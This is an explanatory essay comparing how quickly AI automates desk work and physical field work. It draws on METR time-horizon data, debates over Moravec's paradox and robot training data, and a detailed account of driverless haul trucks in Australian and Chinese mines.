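# Why physical extraction and field work automate more slowly than cognitive tasks

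## Is physical work really automating more slowly?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, such as tractors, welding robots or language models that answer customers' letters. The spread of AI has drawn attention to the division between cognitive and physical tasks. A cognitive task, or desk work, is work that someone could do entirely through a computer without being on site. A physical task needs a body or a machine to move, sense or change material things. Field work is physical work done outdoors or on sites that keep changing, as in mining, farming and construction.

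In late 2026, AI agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, while people still pick most fresh fruit, drive most of the world's mine trucks and do nearly all the fitting and fixing on building sites. The neuroscientist Körding and the labour economist Marinescu write in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that AI "may be eating the pure intelligence sector alive", whereas robots and assembly equipment "aren't doubling in capability every six months". They are probably right, but they give no figures for how fast robots improve, and "slower" can mean several things.

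### What the software record measures

The best-known series on desk work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that "time horizons" on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour, and METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

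A time horizon is a length of task, and has nothing to do with how long the AI runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

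P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the agent succeeds half the time.

A 50% time horizon of a day does not mean that an agent can reliably do a day's work. In an earlier study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope (β) on the software tasks was roughly 0.6. With that slope, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so a 27-hour horizon falls to a little over five hours. At 99%, it falls to about eight minutes. That last figure is only an extrapolation from the curve, since METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

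In critics' checks of the series, the growth rate has held up better than the levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

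A larger doubt is whether tidy benchmark tasks resemble real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The automation of desk work has therefore moved fast but is still some way from complete.

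### Why field work has no such series

METR's 2025 study, which tried to extend the method to other domains, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Driving was the only physical work in its main results. METR used a website that pools Tesla owners' reports to find the average distance the cars' driver-assistance software covered between disengagements (moments when the human driver takes over). It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons on the study's software and reasoning benchmarks doubled every two to six months.

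A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. This is real but thin evidence that one physical task is automating more slowly. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thought that Waymo, the robotaxi company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed. Driving on public roads is also a poor stand-in for laying pipe. For robot arms, METR lists one benchmark, RLBench, and had to assume human times from the length of demonstration recordings. It includes getting better RLBench data among the experiments still to do.

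The gap has practical causes. A time-horizon evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which METR says would take about a day if nothing broke. A thousand attempts at hanging a door would require doors, robots and someone to reset everything after each attempt.

Task length may also be the wrong measure. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By that rule, a day of apple picking is a task of a few seconds, repeated. The hard part is doing it thousands of times at a worker's pace, without bruising the apples, when each one hangs differently, and a 50% horizon measures almost none of that difficulty.

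In the same study, AI agents that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software and reasoning, but the horizons were growing at a similar rate, so screen work was only about two years behind. A large gap in level of performance can therefore mean a short lag if the growth rates match. If robots were a thousandfold behind on some suitable measure, the gap would be ten doublings, which would take three years at the software pace or almost seventeen at the Tesla pace. Nobody has the data to say which pace is closer for field work.

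### Machines replaced muscle first

Physical work does not resist machines by nature, as the history of farming shows. About 40% of American workers worked in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% did in 2000, when farms produced far more food. Higher wages in the cities also drew people off the land, but the country could spare them because machines had taken over ploughing, reaping, threshing and hauling. Tasks that mainly needed strength were automated earlier than desk work. Reapers and threshers were in use more than a century before any machine could draft a passable letter.

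The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, give rough estimates for this longer history. For each of several American industries, they estimated the fraction of tasks still done by people that machines took over each year. The last column below converts their rates into the time it would take to halve the remaining human tasks.

| Sector | Period of the productivity data | Remaining tasks automated per year | Years to halve the remainder |
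| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 |
| Publishing, including software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 22 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 29 |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 35 |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 43 |

The industry with the highest rate makes physical goods in factories, and the one with the lowest is retail, where much of the work is dealing with customers and shelves. Software is ahead of farming, but not by a huge margin. These numbers deserve caution because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to act as a specialist historian, list 150 tasks per industry and label each as automated or not. They call the measurement "heroic" themselves. The periods also end before language models became useful for office work, so the table doesn't show whether desk work has since automated faster than physical work.

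Physical work looks so much slower to automate today partly because two centuries of mechanisation have already taken the tasks that suited machines: the heavy ones, the repetitive ones, and those that a factory could arrange so that every part arrived in the same position. The remaining tasks need perception, dexterity and judgement on the spot, which are easy for people but hard for machines (Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec). Desk work was also partly automated earlier, in calculation and record-keeping, but language models have suddenly made much more of it possible to automate. A comparison in 2026 is therefore between the physical tasks that were hardest to automate and cognitive tasks that have been through much less automation.

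### Three kinds of lag

Much of the disagreement about whether physical work is slower comes from running together three separate quantities.

Capability lag is the time between when machines can do a cognitive task and when they can do a comparable physical one. A model can tell from a photograph that a strawberry is ripe. The lag is how many years later a machine can pick that strawberry as quickly and gently as a farmworker.

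Deployment lag is the time between a machine's first commercial use and its widespread use. American firms were selling petrol tractors in the first decade of the twentieth century, but tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until the mid-1950s, about half a century later.

Displacement is the fall in labour hours needed for a given output once a machine is in use. A machine can be widely used and still displace very little labour. Satellite-guided steering, for example, now keeps tractors on their line, but on most farms a driver still sits in the cab.

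These can differ in practice. In grain farming, the capability lag was, if anything, negative, the deployment lag was long, and displacement was eventually enormous. Farm work automated slowly in the sense that tractors took a long time to spread, but machines were not slow to become capable of the work. The same distinctions apply to AI and field work. Robots might soon match a worker's ability but take decades to spread through orchards, or they might spread quickly but need nearly as many people to tend them.

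### Desk work has a deployment lag too

Call centres are a good test of whether cognitive work is automated quickly once the software exists. The work is done by phone and on screens, and customer service was an early target for chatbots. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest drop is the steepest. It had not fallen year on year in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline looks real and may be speeding up, but it is still small nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

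By contrast, Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes overseas call centre employment as still climbing steeply, and The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) finds Philippine outsourcing, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025, still expanding. Different definitions probably explain part of the conflict, since the Philippine figure covers information technology and business services well beyond call centres. Work moving from rich countries to cheaper ones could also raise offshore numbers while the world total falls. But this shift cannot fully explain the conflict, because Revelio Labs finds call centres stalling or shrinking in middle-income countries as well, while other office work there keeps growing.

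Headcount is also an imperfect guide to displacement. If customers make more enquiries than they did in 2023, the labour needed per enquiry has fallen by more than 5.3%. Revelio Labs quotes the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, as saying that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. That estimate may be partly salesmanship, but it suggests a wide gap between what the software might do and what employers have so far done with it. Firms have to connect it to old systems, decide who answers for its mistakes and wait for contracts to run out. These delays occur even when no robot is involved, so a slow rollout in a mine or an orchard is not by itself evidence that physical work is harder to automate.

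Showing that the lag is longer in the field would take comparable measures of capability, deployment and displacement for physical and cognitive work. For capability, trials would compare robots with humans on time and success rate for the same jobs at sites unfamiliar to the robots, and would be repeated over several years at a fixed level of reliability. The rate of improvement would matter more than the starting point. For deployment, the measure would be the time from the first commercial sale to use at, say, half of the sites where the machine would be profitable, counted the same way for a chatbot and a harvester. For displacement, it would be labour hours per tonne of ore or hectare of crop, compared with labour hours per resolved enquiry, including the hours of the machine's supervisors and mechanics. Mines, farms and building sites can supply a fair amount of the deployment evidence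 and some of the displacement evidence, but very little on capability in this form. At least one case, China's driverless mining fleet, counts against a long lag because it grew very fast after a slow start.

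## Why is physical work harder for machines than desk work?

Nobody has properly measured how far machines lag in field work compared with desk work, so we can't cleanly test the explanations for the gap. We can still ask how each explanation is supposed to work and which known cases fit it.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec stated the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has refined how animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Picking up a cup feels easier than algebra because humans have evolved to be much better at it.

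AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would sample tasks of every kind and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They tend to leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, because these are boring, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because there is almost no progress to discuss. These omissions produce a negative correlation regardless of the relationship across all tasks. The essay also gives a good counterexample in computer vision, which people cited as an illustration of the paradox until deep learning on graphics chips transformed the field around 2012.

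The general form of the paradox is therefore weakly supported. But fruit picking is easy for people and hard for machines no matter which other tasks one samples, and that still needs explaining.

In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) also finds the evolutionary account inadequate but tries to repair it. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore proposes that a skill is hard for machines only if it is old and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communication fails the second condition because an animal gains little from communicating well if its companions can't.

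The genome is also too small for evolution to have encoded the skills themselves. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, while Erdil puts the whole genome at about 400 megabytes, some 250,000 times less. Evolution could instead shape the brain's layout, its learning rules, and the eyes and hands that supply it with experience, but each child still has to practise. On this view, machines lack a learning method that gets good at movement from a few years of experience, and can make up for this only with far more data than a person ever sees.

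On this account, tasks should automate early where selection was weak and data are plentiful. In December 2024, Erdil therefore expected software and the abstract parts of mathematics to be among the first to automate, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to follow later. Software has since moved as predicted, but extrapolating 2024 trends would have led to the same prediction, and Erdil calls the whole picture speculative. Vision fits the repaired version of the argument better than the original. Sight is as old as movement, yet machines became good at it once there were enough labelled photographs and computing power. How soon physical work automates therefore depends a lot on whether anything similar exists for movement.

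### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learn from text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons, and that text is a complete record of the kind of output the models have to produce. Movement leaves no such record. A video of a plumber shows roughly where the hands went, but not how hard they gripped or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. The company Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a problem of "data sparsity".

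The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from Goldberg's (2025) editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a contemporary model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

The first number is easy to reconstruct. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 333 tokens a minute, if a token (the word fragment a language model processes) averages three-quarters of a word. Without sleep, that person would read about 175 million tokens in a year and 17.5 trillion in a hundred thousand years, which is a realistic size for a large training set of that period.

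Goldberg's estimate that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away at current rates of data collection rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs hours of reading, which there is no particular reason to believe. The second is that data collection never speeds up, which was out of date within months. Goldberg seems to mean the figure as a provocation, since he proposes ways of closing the gap in the same editorial. His actual forecast, in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), is that robot surgeons and butlers will not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

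A robotics blog has redone the sum with different assumptions. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens, and supposes that a robot yields ten useful tokens a second for a tenth of the time:

2 trillion / (10 × 31.6 million seconds × 0.1) ≈ 63,000 robot-years

The post rounds this up to 70,000 years. It divides that by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of humans, to get 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. With Goldberg's larger target, the result would be about six years. If robots turned out to learn the same things from simulation and video, only one of the two factors of ten would count, and the six years would become about 60.

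The factors of ten are weakly supported. They come from the proportions in which researchers happened to mix their data, and nobody has shown that an hour of simulated data is as useful as an hour of real data. *It Can Think* acknowledges this, and also that the benefits may not be cumulative. The exercise suggests that the gap could be years or generations, depending on how useful the cheaper kinds of data are.

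### What the cheaper data are worth

Simulation is the most attractive substitute for real-world data because computers can run it faster than real time. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics into a compute problem* describes Nvidia's plan to rely on synthetic data, which is in theory limitless. The approach works for walking. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the robot maker Figure got years of simulated practice in a few hours, and that a four-legged robot trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years could still move after engineers sawed its legs in half.

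Handling objects is different because it depends on friction, slight deformations and exactly where two surfaces touch. Simulators get these a little wrong, and as Goldberg notes, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this with variety, generating 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 environments. According to Understanding AI, the resulting model could put a real apple on a real plate. The institute left out cloth, rope, food, tight insertions and anything granular, which covers much of what farmworkers and builders handle.

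Commercial robotics shows the same contrast. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots that navigate were in commercial use in several industries, while most robots that manipulate objects were still in the lab. Manipulation requires more precision, since a ten-centimetre error that is acceptable when crossing a room is too large when reaching for a glass.

Video of people at work looks more promising than it did when Goldberg wrote. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on over 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that each doubling of the data cut the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, a log-linear law. That error also predicted how well a real robot performed. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed and raised the human video in steps from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step, though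 with only 20 trials per task the individual steps are noisy. Under a log-linear law, however, every further gain of the same size takes as much new data as everything collected so far.

The kind of recording matters a great deal. Pei's survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites one experiment in which 10,000 hours of data from instrumented gloves beat 2 million hours of web video. If that ratio held generally, YouTube's 35,000 years of video would be equivalent to less than 175 years of glove data. This estimate is crude because returns diminish, but it suggests why the mass of video already online hasn't solved the problem.

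The remaining option is to record more real physical work, using fleets of robots or devices that people wear. In November 2025, the startup Generalist AI announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics "is no longer limited by data". It had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It later reported half a million hours. The table converts these and other collections into years of continuous recording.

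| Collection | What it holds | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data of a large vision-language model (Goldberg) | Text and images | 100,000 |
| YouTube (Goldberg) | Video of everything | 35,000 |
| Generalist AI's later dataset | Real-world manipulation | 57 |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel machines (Goldberg) | Robots sorting parcels | 22 |
| *EgoScale* | First-person video of hands | 2.3 |
| Physical Intelligence's first model (It Can Think) | Robot movements | 1.1 |
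| Largest open robot dataset (Understanding AI) | Robot movements | 0.4 |

The largest collection has therefore grown more than fiftyfold since Goldberg's estimate, though partly because it includes data from people wearing devices as well as from robots. Ambi's 22 years of data lack variety. They cover over 100 million parcels, about one every seven seconds, but sorting parcels teaches a robot little about pruning. Goldberg still favours using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell for one job, then collecting data while it works. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics firm Skild, told Understanding AI that this approach has a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot needs a fair amount of data before anyone will use it.

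Fifty-seven years of recordings is more experience than any working plumber has, yet robots still can't do plumbing. Computing power doesn't seem to be the limit either, since Epoch AI finds that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute used for frontier models in other domains. Either robots learn much less efficiently than people, as Erdil's argument implies, or the recordings are missing something important. Roboticists disagree about how much additional data will help. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* covers a 2025 debate in which Aude Billard warned that scaling data without underlying structure would produce brittle systems. Russ Tedrake, who spoke for the data side, still thought that solving robotics "may take decades".

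### Does dexterity need touch?

Machines probably struggle with physical work because they lack a human sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, writes that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

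Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to capture and reproduce, thanks to the telephone, the camera and writing. Nobody has developed a comparable technology for touch, so a model that learns from video alone misses much of the information that guided a person's hand.

Some people who have lost a hand use a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. The hook has essentially no sense of touch, yet people farm, weld and work on building sites with it. So a crude gripper is mechanically good enough for a lot of field work, and automating that work doesn't require an artificial hand with 17,000 sensors.

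I think both sides are right about different things. The woman did light the match, and she still had feeling in the rest of her hand, so the experiment is good evidence that fingertip touch makes people fast but poor evidence that they need it. Speed does matter commercially, because a robot that is four times slower than a worker but runs 20 hours a day does only five hours' worth of human work, against eight in a normal shift. The split hook is controlled by a human brain that has spent decades learning how objects behave. It shows that the hardware is sufficient with a good enough controller, but not how to train such a controller on recordings without touch. The hook also helps least with work that people do by feel because they can't see it, such as reaching a fastener inside a cabinet.

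Physical Intelligence tested a robot with simple grippers on a set of household challenges, including turning a key in a lock, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average. That is better than one would expect from Brooks's argument, but far worse than a tradesman would do. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot, in one case because its gripper would not fit inside a shirt sleeve.

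### Why practice costs so much

A machine can also learn without recordings, by trying things and keeping what works. This suits code and mathematics very well because a program passes or fails its tests, and proof-checking software accepts or rejects a proof, usually quickly and at very little cost. The model can then try again from the same starting point.

Physical practice happens in real time. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot from a distance to record its movements, and Goldberg told The Robot Report that "every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data". At ten minutes per attempt, a robot learning to hang doors would need 19 years to make a million attempts. A thousand robots could make them in a week, but someone would have to buy the robots and replace the doors they broke.

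A robot learning by trial and error also learns very little from its early attempts. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail. When rewarded only for success, the hand never learned, because its random movements never drove the nail in and so never earned a reward. When also rewarded for intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, though with an awkward grip. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours. So even trial-and-error learning works much better with human demonstrations, which are scarce.

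Machines that do physical work also wear out. Pei reports that one open-source robot hand ran 10,000 cycles without failure, and that a manufacturer claims over 300,000 grasps for another. A fruit picker who grasps something every three seconds makes 9,600 grasps in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 10,000 cycles is about a day's work, and 300,000 grasps is about a month of daily shifts.

Many mistakes in the field are also permanent or slow to show. Nobody can undo pouring a foundation or cutting a gas pipe. A bruise on an apple may take hours to appear, and a bad pipe joint may not leak for months, by which time it is too late to tell the robot which movement was wrong.

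Tasks that are hard to practise or check aren't all physical. AI as Normal Technology points out that no machine can grade millions of legal arguments instantly and accurately. Some physical tasks are easier, since walking transfers well from simulation and a scanner can confirm that a parcel landed in the right bin. I think the difficulty of practice explains the order in which machines learned skills better than evolutionary age does, because walking is at least as old as grasping, and robots learned to walk well first.

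### Copying software and building machines

Even if a robot could prune vines as well as a person, deploying it widely would take time. When a developer improves a language model, every customer can have the new version the same day. Running the model takes chips and electricity, but a data centre can switch these from reviewing contracts to writing code in moments. Pruning more vineyards takes more robots, which people have to build, deliver, install and repair, and which stand idle when there is nothing to prune.

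Robot software can also be copied freely, but only to robots with the same body. Robot hands differ in joints, strength and response times. Pei finds little evidence that skills involving contact carry over between differently shaped hands without further training.

It is disputed how far machine prices could fall. Chips became cheap by shrinking, but a machine that has to lift a crate can't shrink nearly as much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as guessing that today's machines are perhaps four times larger than they need to be, which would allow a fourfold price cut. That looks too pessimistic for components. The Shadow robotic hand costs over $100,000, while Pei lists a newer hand with 22 independently driven joints at about $6,500. The two are not equivalent, but design and volume can evidently lower prices without shrinking the machine. Large machines are still expensive. Rivière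 and Denain give an estimate of $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from containers, and an employee still has to bring it to the right place.

The workplace has to change to suit the machine, and this often costs more than the machine itself. Warehouse robots are reliable largely because their owners can create a structured environment, one arranged so that little unexpected happens. Amazon's Vulcan picking arm, for example, works in an area closed to people. This kind of rebuilding is slow even when the technology is ready. Electric power, an example cited in AI as Normal Technology, took 40 years to replace steam in factories, partly because owners had laid out their buildings around a central engine and its drive shafts.

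Field sites are harder to rearrange than factories. A builder works on a different plot every few months, and a grower can't move an orchard indoors. Mines are the exception, because a single company controls the roads, the traffic and who may enter.

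## How did mines make haul trucks driverless, and why did it take so long?

A haul truck in an open-pit mine carries rock from a digger to a crusher or a waste dump, then drives back empty for another load. Few outdoor jobs suit a machine better, because the route hardly changes from one hour to the next. Yet the first commercial driverless trucks arrived only in 2008, well over a decade after the first field tests. China now has more of them than any other country, but Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026) puts the driverless share of its mine trucks at only about 10%.

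### One trip, step by step

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless trucks and the positioning system, radio network and dispatch software that run them. *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, in which staff program the mine's haul routes, loading points and dumps into the system before any truck moves. Dispatch software then assigns each truck to a digger and a dump and sends it a route by radio.

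The truck finds its position with high-precision satellite receivers. Wheel sensors and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, track its movement between satellite readings. An on-board computer compares the position with the planned route and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Computer control takes little extra machinery because the steering wheel and pedals in most modern trucks already control the truck through electronic signals.

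A stored map can't show a rock that fell off another truck a minute ago, so radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan for obstacles, and the truck stops if something is in the way. According to the trade magazine Mining Technology, the trucks at Yimin, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, can also turn round in a single manoeuvre when the road is impassable, and the system updates their map within minutes.

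Driverless trucks need radio coverage in every active part of a mine, and the mine changes shape as people dig. At Yimin, each base station covers only 500 to 600 metres. Satellite signals can fail too. At one mine in Hainan, disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade them for several hours a day.

People are the remaining danger, because surveyors, mechanics and road crews still have to enter the area where the trucks run. Their vehicles carry satellite receivers and report their positions to the network, which creates a protective "bubble" around each one and controls how nearby trucks respond. Workers also carry an emergency stop that shuts down the driverless machines in the area, and untrained staff may not enter. The owner can require everyone on site to carry this equipment, so a truck usually receives the other vehicle's position by radio. This removes much of the perception problem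 that a robotaxi faces when it has to recognise a stranger stepping off the kerb.

### How the mine and the truck adapted to each other

Price and colleagues give the example of a Caterpillar 793F, a common mine truck 8.3 metres wide. With human drivers, the road is usually about 3.5 truck widths across, or 29 metres. With driverless trucks, it is about four truck widths, or 32 to 34 metres, because on a narrower road the sensors more often falsely detect obstacles at the edge. At T-junctions, the earth banks beside the road have to be 10 to 20 metres further back, or a turning truck would detect the bank in front of it and stop.

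Because the road runs down the side of the pit, widening it by a few metres makes the pit wall less steep overall, so the mine must dig out more waste rock to reach the same ore. Graders and dozers must also work longer to keep the surface free of potholes and ruts. After the equipment is in place, a mine typically needs about 12 months to bring the trucks up to full use, while staff refine the routes and learn to work around them.

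*Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 sources on open-pit metal mines, concludes that the right road width is still a research question at each site, so these figures are not fixed rules. It recommends designing the pit separately for driverless and conventional trucks and comparing the two designs, since a design that suits one type of truck may waste money with the other.

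Suppliers have begun to reduce the changes a mine must make to use their systems. EACON, the largest Chinese supplier, reports in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that it cut the minimum road width for its system by more than 20% in half a year. It also reports that it got trucks running on public 4G networks, which spares some mines from building their own 5G network. These are the company's own statements, but both changes address real costs for mines.

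The truck is changing too. In July 2026 a coal mine in Inner Mongolia started using the AT150, a 136-tonne electric truck with no cab and no fixed front. According to International Mining's *Bidirectional, cabless & autonomous electric truck goes into operation* (2026), it can drive up to a digger in one direction and leave in the other, so it doesn't need space for a U-turn. In a release by EACON Mining Technology (2026), a company executive described the larger change as "removing the assumption that mining equipment must be designed around a driver". For most of the technology's history, engineers added sensors to trucks built for people and rebuilt the roads to suit the sensors.

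### From the first trials to the Pilbara

In *Autonomous haulage technologies in iron ore*, Price (2019) recalls seeing driverless trucks on trial in 1994. Komatsu released the first commercial system in 2008, and Codelco, the Chilean copper company, was the first big user. Also in 2008, Rio Tinto began a commercial-scale trial at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia.

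The delay before 2008 was probably mostly technical, since the system needs accurate positioning, reliable radio and good sensors all to work together. The delay afterwards is harder to explain, because by then the trucks worked. In 2017, nine years after Rio Tinto began its trial, driverless trucks moved about a quarter of the material in its Pilbara mines. By August 2026 its truck fleet there was more than 90% autonomous, according to Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Rio Tinto took about 18 years to get that far, even though it was a pioneer with huge mines and plenty of capital, and paid high wages.

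Driverless trucks spread slowly partly because buyers took a long time to be convinced. Price and colleagues quote a Caterpillar manager who said in 2018 that the company had only recently stopped having to educate the industry about the benefits. Conversion also disrupts a working mine for a year or so, and a mine with trucks from several manufacturers needed a system that would run on all of them. Roy Hill, another Pilbara iron ore mine, finished converting its 78 Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks in late 2025. Epiroc, which supplied the system, calls Roy Hill the largest driverless mine of its kind. Chimbwanda and colleagues list the lack of a specific regulatory framework in the United States as another barrier to adoption.

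In April 2026, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" driverless truck, with a payload of 290 tonnes (Komatsu 2026), at a gold mine in Nevada. That is an average of about 55 trucks a year over 18 years. The number of driverless trucks outside China is still growing gradually. The data firm GlobalData counted 1,518 in July 2024 and 1,742 a year later, an increase of 15%, according to Mining Technology. Australia had 1,024 of these, Canada 344 and Chile 208.

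### How many driverless trucks does China have?

China started later and has grown much faster, but the published counts differ. The China National Coal Association counted 88 autonomous vehicles in open-pit coal mines in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025, according to *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, a Xinhua report by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. GlobalData counted only 2,090 in the whole country in July 2025, out of 3,832 worldwide.

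A difference in coverage narrows the gap slightly. China Energy News (中国能源报, 2026) describes the 4,000 as all the driverless trucks running in Chinese mines, and open-pit coal mines had 87.7% of them, or about 3,500. But this doesn't explain GlobalData's lower figure, because its count also included mines other than coal mines.

Timing explains more of the gap of 1,900 trucks. The association's figure is for the end of 2025, five months after GlobalData's. EACON says it had over 1,600 active trucks in June 2025. If its market share was already the 53% it reports for June 2026, the country had about 3,000 trucks. Growth in the second half of 2025 would then account for roughly half the gap.

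The other half looks like an undercount by GlobalData. It counted 562 trucks for July 2024, but the coal association had already counted 1,131 in 2023, according to Stock News' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Tech Edition (2025) gives more than 1,500 for September 2024. GlobalData probably missed trucks at mines that publish little. If so, some of the near-fourfold rise it recorded by July 2025 came from counting existing trucks it had missed before.

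The latest count is EACON's estimate of about 6,000 active trucks in June 2026, with around 1,500 added in the first half of the year. EACON has an interest in a growing market, but its estimate puts the total at about 4,500 at the end of 2025, which fits the association's "over 4,000". *无人驾驶矿卡加快规模化落地* (Economic Daily 经济日报, 2026) reports that nearly 8,500 driverless systems had been shipped by the same date. Some of those systems are not yet running and others have left service, so 6,000 is the better measure of trucks at work.

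| Date | Driverless trucks in China | What the figure covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 88 | Open-pit coal mines | Chen and colleagues |
| 2023 | 1,131 | Open-pit coal mines | Stock News |
| July 2024 | 562 | GlobalData's count | Mining Technology |
| September 2024 | Over 1,500 | In operation | Tech Edition |
| July 2025 | 2,090 | GlobalData's count | Mining Technology |
| End of 2025 | Over 4,000 | In operation, all mines | China Energy News |
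| June 2026 | About 6,000 | Active, all mines | EACON Group |
| June 2026 | Nearly 8,500 | Shipped to date | Economic Daily |

Growth is fast by any of these measures, but slower than the industry expected. In May 2025, The Express Tribune reported that a coal association forecast more than 5,000 trucks by the end of that year and 10,000 by 2026.

Counting trucks also exaggerates China's lead, because Chinese driverless trucks tend to be smaller. Those at Yimin carry 90 tonnes each. If China's 6,000 trucks averaged that, they could carry 540,000 tonnes at once. The 1,742 trucks elsewhere could carry about 505,000 tonnes if they all matched Komatsu's 290-tonne model. Neither assumption is quite right, but the two fleets are much closer in capacity than in number.

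### Why China's fleet grew so fast

Small trucks are part of the explanation. Mine operators normally prefer a few very large trucks because each truck needs a driver on every shift. Without drivers, the advantage of large trucks shrinks, and smaller trucks are cheaper to buy and automate.

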